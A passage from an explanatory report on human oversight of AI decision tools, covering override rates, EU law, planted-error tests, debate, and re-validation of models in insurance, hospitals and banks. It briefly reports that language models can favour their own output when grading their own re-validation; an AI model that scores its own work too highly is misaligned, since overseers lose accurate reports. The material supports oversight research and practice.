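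Because total volume had grown 3.1 times, these percentages understate the change. The table scales the figures to 100 pull requests at the start of 2025.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but nine times as many changes went without any human review. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically, so for those changes the system's output became the decision.

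The steady revert rate is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert, like a late override, happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. He et al. warn that reverts miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. People might also notice fewer problems because fewer of them read the code.

Human review of code has also declined at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed a smaller share of changes with traceable AI involvement than of other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for the AI changes and 46 per cent for the others. The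 decline among the other changes suggests that AI authorship isn't the only cause, although some of them probably contained AI code that left no trace.

Many of the remaining human reviewers use AI in their reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers surveyed used it to understand a change or guide their review. This may well help them find more bugs, but if the same model wrote the change and explains it to the reviewer, the reviewer's approval is weaker evidence that the change was checked independently.

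### What a low override rate shows

A low override rate sounds alarming in a story about a fatal mistake, but a very good tool would produce one too. If a tool is wrong on a share *e* of cases, and staff override a share *d* of its wrong answers and *f* of its right ones, then:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Many combinations give the same override rate as in Spain. In each row below, staff override 50 out of 1,000 cases. The numbers in the rows are invented, and each case has only two possible answers.

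| Tool and staff | Tool's mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Right answers overturned | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, alert staff | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Poor tool, passive staff | 300 | 45 | 5 | 260 |
| Poor tool, random overrides | 300 | 15 | 35 | 320 |

A manager who saw only the 5 per cent couldn't tell these apart. A high rate isn't reassuring by itself either, because staff may be ignoring a useful tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and seldom changed a decision to match any score.

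Organisations learn more by checking whether staff override the tool more often when it is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call these "corrective overrides" in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later version of the Allegheny study. They could look for them because the county could later work out what each score should have been. Most organisations don't have the correct answers to compare against, and can't get them by counting overrides more carefully.

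A low rate of changes limits how many errors staff can be correcting. Polish clerks changed fewer than 1 per cent of profiles, so if 10 per cent were wrong, at least nine in ten of the wrong ones went uncorrected. The rate also shows that the system had the real authority over the final step, because in more than 99 per cent of cases the outcome would have been the same if the clerk had had no power to change it.

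Even this may understate staff's influence on the result, because they often enter the information the tool uses. A clerk who wanted someone to have a different profile could have picked a different one of the 22 answers, and the records would have shown that she accepted the computer's recommendation.

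## Human approval and other checks at the moment of decision

Polish clerks could change any profile the computer produced but hardly ever did. European lawmakers still rely heavily on people in the clerks' position, assuming that someone who approves an AI tool's output can catch its mistakes. Much therefore depends on what the law requires of that person and on whether their employer helps them form their own judgement.

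### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy that includes the amendments of July 2026, sets out the oversight rules for companies that build these systems. They must design each system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires companies to enable the people overseeing the system "to remain aware" of it.

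Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why it mentions automation bias and no other cognitive bias. They also argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between a system's maker and its user. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank that buys the software decides how many loan applications each employee must process a day.

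Teaching people about automation bias may prevent some errors. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave people simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that sometimes failed. The training made people less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events it had failed to flag. Two-person crews made both kinds of mistake about as often as people working alone.

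The result for crews matters because the Act sometimes requires a second person to check a system's output. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image of their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing and border control. Separate checks should work better than a crew working together, provided the second person doesn't see the first person's answer.

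The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

A bank that allowed ninety seconds per loan and penalised overrides would struggle to show that its staff had the necessary authority and support. But the article doesn't mention time or workload, and leaves organisations free to arrange their own staffing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that "effective" oversight and recognition of automation bias are hard to define, and therefore hard to test for.

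None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit and policing. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by Annex I, such as AI in medical devices. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims for burst pipes, so the hypothetical insurer's assistant is probably not a high-risk system.

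### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already applies and covers many tools that the AI Act leaves out. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation can make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even with a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

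A bank could seemingly avoid the GDPR's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee sign every refusal, then arguing that a person made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a related argument in the case that led to the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

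The court disagreed. Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused consumers whose scores were too low. When a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself an automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies.

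The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, because it wouldn't have made a decision. The lender might have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan, while the score had much of the real authority. The ruling makes that distinction a legal test, because a score can count as a decision if others draw strongly on it, whoever signs the letter. The court didn't set a percentage for how often staff must follow a tool's recommendations, so lawyers could dispute whether the test covers a tool whose recommendations staff reject 15 per cent of the time.

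A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people rely heavily on a tool, because they might have reached the same answers without it. An organisation could test this by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. Suppose the insurer's handlers refuse 95 of every 100 claims that the assistant recommends refusing. If they would refuse 90 of them without seeing the recommendation, the assistant makes little difference. If they would refuse only 55, it leads to about 40 more refusals per 100 such claims.

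Part of the court's reasoning depended on the fact that one company had passed the score to another. It is less clear how far the ruling covers a tool that an organisation runs itself. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner saw wider consequences for AI, because organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions much as lenders use credit scores.

Article 22 could still change, because the EU is revising the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop proposed changes to the article. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament is due to settle its own in February.

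### Ben Green's objection

The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human signature, but it doesn't make the person who signs any better at catching mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some emphasise that staff may depart from its output, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of these policies, whichever approach they take, rest on the untested assumption that people can judge an algorithm's advice well. He reads the evidence as showing that they mostly can't.

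He then argues that such a policy can do harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, which gives the algorithm legitimacy without making it any better. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer. In Spain, for example, police officers could overrule a risk score but rarely did, so having that power may have made the system sound safer than it was.

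Before the agency adopts the tool, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The Allegheny screeners corrected many of the scores that were too low, which shows that people can sometimes do this job. Green's proposal could accommodate them, because the county had evidence that its staff could tell good scores from bad ones. A harder problem is that requiring public approval for every tool would delay useful ones, and while an agency waited, its staff would keep making decisions without them.

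### What a named approver adds

Financial regulators now share some of these doubts. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). According to an earlier version of the article, regulators think it is not enough for people to check individual outputs of generative AI, and want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which they use it.

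Some of the firms they supervise had reached a similar view. At three roundtables the Bank of England (2026) held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants thought that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes and on limiting what a system can do. But in June 2026, members of the Bank's AI consortium still listed a human in the loop, alongside auditable records of decisions, among the features that can make generative AI more transparent (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

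Defenders of human approval can reply that it preserves accountability even if it catches few errors. A customer who has lost money needs a person who must answer for the loss, and Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) notes that financial supervisors insist nobody can transfer accountability. Some evidence also suggests that accountability makes people more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), another laboratory study by Skitka and colleagues, participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors when using an automated aid.

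But a name on a form can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, in which the human operator absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The bankers who had to explain the computer's loan decisions were close to this position. If the insurer expects a handler to approve 300 claims a day, the manager who set that target has more influence than the handler over how many mistakes get through.

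The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who should be accountable. The regulators would hold someone responsible for the process, and that person can change targets, staffing and the tool. The UK already makes named senior managers at financial firms answerable for their areas, although the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks this regime doesn't fully settle who is accountable when an AI tool replaces human decisions altogether. The insurer could name both a handler for each claim and a manager for the process, but naming the handler is much more useful if she has a practical way to judge the claim.

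### Recording an answer first

An employer can ask staff to record their own answer before the software shows them the tool's answer. Staff then have to read the case file themselves, and they read it without knowing the tool's answer. The employer also gets a record of where staff and the tool disagree. In an experiment with trainee teachers, answering first made participants less susceptible to misleading advice.

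Asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's can also make them resist good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer overall, presumably because radiologists have to look at the image anyway.

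That resistance can cause more errors than it prevents if the tool is much better than the person. In the earlier example, the assistant is right on 950 claims in 1,000 and the handler on 800, and they disagree on 230. If answering first makes her stick to her own view in an extra tenth of those disagreements, chosen no better than at random, she corrects about 4 more of the assistant's mistakes and adds 19 of her own. The insurer could avoid this by sending disagreements to a supervisor instead of letting the handler settle them.

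Having reviewers answer every claim before seeing the assistant's answer would also lose much of the time the assistant saves. If reading a file takes ten minutes and accepting an answer takes one, doing this for all 10,000 claims adds 1,500 hours of work a month, compared with 75 hours for a random 5 per cent.

Radiologists have long worked in roughly this order. American rules for older mammography software required them to read the image before looking at the computer's marks. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without such software, and found that using it brought no improvement on any measure. The study didn't test the order itself, since no group saw the marks first, and today's software is far better. The direct evidence for answering first still comes from experiments rather than routine practice.

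### Asking for both sides

A user can also ask the tool for the strongest argument for each option before it recommends one. In the farming cooperative trial, the agent usually argued for one method, and many analysts never asked about another. A claims handler who reads the arguments for paying and for refusing a claim at least learns that there is a choice, and can look up the facts on which they differ.

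The closest evidence comes from research on debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked judges to answer hard questions about a text they hadn't read. Some judges heard two human experts argue for opposing answers, while others heard a single expert, who argued for the right answer half the time. Judges who heard both sides were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who heard one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. People who judged these debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had only the question.

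These laboratory studies used questions with one right answer, and the debaters could quote the text. An assistant that invented a quotation for the weaker side would be much less helpful. The judges also did not know which side was more likely to be right. If a claims handler's assistant is right on 99 routine claims in 100, the opposing arguments she reads would mostly be for wrong answers, and some would be good enough to persuade her. The technique suits close cases and value judgements better than routine claims, and someone still has to read twice as much.

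### Interfaces that slow people down

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One version asked people for their own answer first, one made them wait for the AI's suggestion, and one showed the suggestion only if they clicked for it. As a group, the three versions reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

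People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an employer that chose its software by staff satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective version. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from these designs than others did.

Participants did the task online in one session and had nothing to lose by waiting. An employee who faces the same thirty-second delay 100 times a day loses 50 minutes, and may learn to check her phone until the button appears. Asking her to enter a fact from the file, such as the date of the storm, would be harder to ignore, but that idea also needs testing at work. The Smith School of Business' *Beware the AI Trojan Horse at Work* advises employers to budget time for verification, which seems a sensible condition for any of these designs, because staff with a fixed target would otherwise have to make up the delay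 somewhere else.

### Prompt feedback

People can learn when to doubt a tool if they find out soon enough that it was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, unsure participants were less likely to follow a consistently wrong adviser if they saw the correct answers. Experiencing failures in training also seems to help. In a simulated control room, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked it more carefully afterwards, but still did not check it completely.

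Weather forecasters are the best-known example from ordinary work. They learn within a day whether it rained, and studies since the 1970s have found that American forecasters' stated chances of rain quite closely match how often it rains. Forecasters were not randomly assigned to receive feedback, so this suggests, but does not prove, that quick feedback improves their estimates.

Most organisations would have to create the feedback themselves. The insurer could have an experienced checker review 20 of each handler's claims a month and give the handler the results within days. The results should include the assistant's correct recommendations, because a handler who hears only about failures will think the assistant is worse than it is and may start rejecting good advice. But if the assistant is wrong on 1 per cent of claims, each handler will hear about an error only about once every five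 months, which is very little to learn from.

### Planted errors

Airports face the same problem in an extreme form, because a screener may never see a real bomb. They use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary passenger's bag. The software then tells the screener that the image was a test, whether they reported it or missed it. This lets the airport measure vigilance and gives screeners regular practice and feedback.

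Practice matters because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found much the same in a hospital. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent, so they could evidently recognise many of the cancers that they or their colleagues had missed in ordinary work.

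Planted errors also let an organisation estimate how many real ones get through. If staff catch *s* of *S* planted errors and also find *n* real ones, and if the two kinds are equally easy to notice, then:

estimated real errors = *n* × *S* ÷ *s*

Suppose the insurer plants 40 wrong recommendations in a month, and its handlers catch 10 of them along with 30 real mistakes. They are catching about a quarter of the errors, so the assistant probably made about 120 real mistakes, of which 90 got through. With only 40 planted errors, the real total could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 210. The insurer still learns much more from this test than from its override rate, because the test helps it tell whether overrides are rare because the tool is good or because staff are inattentive.

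The method's weak point is its assumption that planted and real errors are equally noticeable. Handlers may learn to recognise the plants, or the insurer may plant crude mistakes while the assistant makes subtle ones. Airport screeners can also score well on planted images while the rest of the checkpoint fails. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover American investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

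Of the checks described here, planting errors has the best record of use in real workplaces, but mainly as a way to measure vigilance. Airports can hardly show whether the practice makes screeners find more real bombs, because real bombs are so rare. Most tests with AI tools, including Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, have taken place outside ordinary work.

The insurer's software must withdraw every planted refusal before a claimant receives it, and handlers should know that the tests happen, even if they don't know when. If managers use the scores to punish handlers, the handlers may start rejecting any recommendation that looks slightly odd, including correct ones. The tests also cover only the kinds of error that someone at the insurer thought to plant, so a handler could catch every planted error in a month when the assistant had started making a different kind of mistake.

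## Periodic re-validation of AI tools

Re-validation is a fresh test of whether a tool already in use is still fit for its current job. Organisations need it because planted errors test whether staff are paying attention, not whether the tool has changed. Suppose the hypothetical insurer tested its claims assistant before buying it. Since then, the vendor may have updated the software and the mix of claims may have shifted. The assistant's advice, once shown in an optional side panel, is now a pre-filled answer that handlers must justify changing, so mistakes that once had little effect may now reach claimants.

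### Running a re-validation

The insurer would start by listing its AI tools and how staff actually use them. Its purchase records might describe the assistant as an adviser on household claims. Software logs and conversations with handlers might show that another team uses it for claims from shops and offices, or that supervisors use its refusals to decide whom to investigate for fraud. The insurer needs separate evidence for each of these uses.

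It would then rank the uses by how much harm a mistake could do, how easily someone could reverse it and how likely anyone is to notice the mistake. A refusal of an injury claim would rank high, because the claimant may be unable to work and may not know how to appeal, while a summary that a handler reads beside the original file would rank low.

The ranking determines how thoroughly to test each use, while agreed triggers determine when:

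| Trigger | Example at the insurer | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A year has passed since the last full test | Every high-ranking use |
| New version | The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Both versions on the same claims |
| New use | A team adopts the assistant for shops and offices | Commercial claims, before handlers rely on it |
| Drift | Random checks find more errors, or the mix of claims changes | The types of claim affected |

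For the test, staff randomly select claims of each type. Experienced checkers decide each claim from its file without seeing the assistant's answer, and the insurer compares their decisions with the assistant's.

The insurer should decide in advance what it will do with each possible result, because managers who have already cut staff will be tempted to explain a bad one away. It could keep the assistant as it is, restrict it to the types of claim it passed on, make handlers answer first on the types it failed, or switch it off. The choice also depends on how accurate handlers are without the assistant. An assistant that is wrong on 6 per cent of injury claims would fail a 5 per cent limit, but if handlers working alone are wrong on 15 per cent, withdrawing it would make decisions worse.

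### How many claims to check

The error-bound formula gives the sample size. If staff check 59 complex claims and find no errors, the insurer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant is wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of such claims. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, they would need 299 checks without an error.

A plan that allows no errors is hard on good tools. An assistant that is wrong on only 1 per cent of complex claims is well inside a 5 per cent limit, but it has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one error in 59 claims. Larger samples let the insurer tolerate an error or two with the same confidence:

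| Errors allowed | Checks needed to show a rate below 5% | Checks needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a tool wrong on 1% of claims passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The insurer has to choose a row before it starts checking claims. If staff could extend the check from 59 claims to 93 after finding one error, an assistant that was wrong on 5 per cent of claims would have another way to pass, by making no more errors. Its chance of passing would rise from about 5 to 7.5 per cent.

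The right limit depends on the decision the test will inform. In the earlier example, a £30 check that saves £2,000 whenever it catches a mistake is worth making if the assistant is wrong more than 1.5 per cent of the time. To show that handlers can safely stop checking a type of claim, the insurer would therefore need a bound of 1.5 per cent, which takes 199 checks without an error.

Complex claims are also scarce. If they make up 2 per cent of 10,000 claims a month, a sample of 59 uses nearly a third of the month's 200 complex claims. A sample of 299 would need every complex claim from about six weeks.

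Between full tests, smaller random checks can detect drift. Suppose staff check 50 routine claims a month and run a full test whenever they find three or more errors. While the assistant's error rate is 1 per cent, chance alone will trigger a full test in only about one month in 70. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the check has a 46 per cent chance of detecting the change in any one month and an 84 per cent chance of detecting it within three.

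### Why general scores aren't enough

Published benchmarks are a poor substitute for an employer's own re-validation, even though research groups update them whenever a new model appears. A benchmark score is an average over tasks that may have little to do with the employer's work. Suppose half of a benchmark tests coding and half tests reading documents. One model scores 90 per cent on coding and 70 per cent on documents, while another scores 70 and 90. Both average 80 per cent, but the second is much better with documents, which is what matters for reading claims.

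Even the documents score might not predict performance on the insurer's files, which could include handwritten invoices and photographs of damage that the benchmark didn't cover. The insurer would have to run both models on its own claims to find out which is better.

People, or at least a different tool, should grade the results of a re-validation. Language models can favour their own output when grading, so a tool that grades its own re-validation may give itself too high a score.

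### The Epic sepsis model

American hospitals learned the value of local tests from a much simpler tool, a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic built the model into the patient-record software it sells, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly.

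*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

The practical results were worse than that score might suggest. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with about 7 per cent of all patients. It also gave doctors little help with the cases they were missing, since only 7 per cent of patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly.

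Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do before using the model. If so, that is also a reason to test locally, because a hospital can't know how well it has tuned a model until it compares the alerts with what happened to its own patients.

In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off sepsis alerts rose from 9 to 21 per cent around the arrival of Covid-19. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of these patients were probably sicker, so the rise doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. But the rise was a clear reason to test the model again, and hospitals could see it without knowing who had sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020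 because of spurious alerts.

In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

Michigan researchers later found another problem with how people measured the model's success. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested how often the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't. It did so 87 per cent of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62 per cent with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 per cent with scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A re-validation therefore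 has to use only the information available when the tool's advice is supposed to help.

### How American banks test their models

Re-validation is most developed in banking, because banks have long used statistical models to set interest rates, estimate losses and decide who gets credit. In April 2011, two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on managing the risks of these models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

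The central idea in SR 11-7 is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can identify a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. SR 11-7 says this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch has the wrong incentive, while one who finds a serious fault but can't delay the launch has too little influence. At the insurer, the manager who promised savings from the assistant shouldn't decide whether it passed.

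SR 11-7 divided validation into three parts: assessing whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what happened, which is called *outcomes analysis*. For example, if a model predicts that 3 per cent of a group of borrowers will default, the bank later counts how many did.

The regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and outcomes analysis but is looser about who reviews a model and how often:

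| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | Banks generally, according to how they use models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Effective challenge | Reviewers need the right incentives, competence and influence | Reviewers need expertise, independence and the standing to force a change |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation |
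| How often | Review each model at least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and rate of change |
| Outcomes analysis | A core part of validation | A core part of validation |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

For the annual review in SR 11-7, banks had to consider whether a model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was enough, but they didn't have to repeat the full validation. The regulators called it good practice to repeat it "at some fixed interval". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin notes that the agency had already told community banks that its guidance didn't require annual model validation.

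Flexible timing makes sense if banks test each model as often as it needs. After a year, there may be little new evidence for testing a model that estimates losses on 30-year mortgages, while a fraud model can be out of date within weeks. But a bank can also use flexibility to postpone an awkward test. A fixed date is crude, but it removes the need to argue that a test is due.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Regulators had already adopted rules in 2021 stating that guidance doesn't have the force of law, so this was less of a change than it seems. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, calls SR 26-2 a rewrite rather than a tweak. That fairly describes its tone and scope, although a bank with a sound programme under the old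 guidance could keep most of that programme.

The exclusion of generative and agentic AI matters more for tools like the insurer's assistant. The regulators say they excluded these systems because they are new and changing quickly. SR 26-2 still covers other kinds of AI, so a bank that scores loan applications with a conventional machine-learning model has detailed advice on validating it. If the bank replaces that model with a generative one that reads the application and writes a recommendation, the guidance no longer applies, and the bank must rely on its general risk management. An opinion article in American Banker argues that this leaves every department to update its own assumptions, and asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical work.

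### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order of September 2026 and uses it for the technologies that American law had called artificial intelligence. Because SR 26-2 already covers other models, the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems.

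The OCC groups the framework's 16 components, such as testing, human control and performance monitoring, under six headings. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. Examiners can judge a use by its potential consequences, how much the bank has handed over to the system, and how closely people oversee it, instead of by how advanced the technology is. The OCC's example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

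This is a sensible way to rank tools for re-validation. By the same reasoning, the insurer's assistant became riskier when its answers moved onto the form, even though the software stayed the same.

According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is for, what data it can use and what actions it can take, both before deployment and after any material change. The bank may also reassess the risk of each use when something material changes. The summary lists three factors that may affect how often the bank validates a system and how independent the reviewers are: how fast the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same question, and whether a vendor updates it continuously.

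The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An assistant whose answers vary between runs is harder to test, because it could pass a single run by chance. The insurer could run each test claim several times and count it as a failure if any run produced a wrong answer.

The framework is much less specific than the procedure above, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and doesn't require them to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably study it anyway, since it shows what examiners might ask.

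According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, American regulators have also introduced standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. This could spare banks some unnecessary work. But if a tool wrongly refuses loans to good customers, those customers bear most of the harm, and the error may never become a material financial risk to the bank.

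### India's guidance

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), has taken a firmer approach. Its first draft guidance, in 2024, covered only models used in credit. The RBI (2026) published a broader draft in June, explaining that financial firms were increasingly using models, including AI, in many other decisions. It issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026.

According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), the Reserve Bank of India's guidance covers a wide range of banks, lenders and credit information companies. Under the guidance, these firms should rank their models by risk and review the ranking at least once a year, or sooner if a trigger requires it. A board committee should approve any model in the highest tier. Firms should also arrange independent validation of models they buy, even when the vendor has supplied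 its own validation or a certificate.

The RBI also wants people to be able to override, suspend or deactivate AI systems, and wants reviews to address automation bias and decision fatigue. Such a re-validation would examine how staff use the tool as well as how accurate it is. An assistant could pass every test when tested on its own, even if the handlers responsible for catching its mistakes had stopped reading the files.

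The June draft brought generative AI into the same framework as older models, according to *The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles*, a commentary by the analyst firm Chartis. American regulators excluded generative AI from SR 26-2 because it was changing quickly, but rapid change is also a reason to test a tool more often. The draft would also have required firms to tell customers when AI drives a financial decision, according to DSCI (2026), an Indian data-protection body. It's too early to know how firms will apply the final version, and the RBI has said further requirements for AI may follow.

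### Cost and missing answers

Re-validation takes skilled people away from other work. If an experienced checker costs the insurer £100 per complex claim, checking 59 claims costs £5,900 and checking 299 costs about £30,000. A small firm with a dozen AI tools couldn't afford to test each one this way every year.

Whether re-validation is worth the cost depends on how much an undetected fault could lose the insurer. Suppose the assistant's error rate on the insurer's 200 complex claims a month rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The assistant would then make eight more wrong decisions a month, and if each costs £2,000, the insurer would lose an extra £16,000 a month. Testing 59 claims would cost much less than one month's extra losses. But if a tool only sorts incoming letters into folders, and staff can move a misplaced letter in seconds, the insurer could reasonably wait for complaints.

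Cases with no known right answer are a harder problem. Suppose checkers can't settle 10 of the 59 complex claims. The insurer can't drop them and report only that the assistant got the other 49 right, because the unsettled claims are probably the difficult ones. In the worst case, the assistant was wrong on all 10, or 17 per cent of the sample. An honest report would give both the result for the 49 settled claims and the worst case, and let managers decide whether to accept the uncertainty.

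The insurer can sometimes reduce that uncertainty by waiting for appeals or by asking a second expert. If a question is about values, such as how generous to be when the evidence is weak, managers have to set a policy before the insurer can test whether the assistant follows it.

### Secret and fast-changing models

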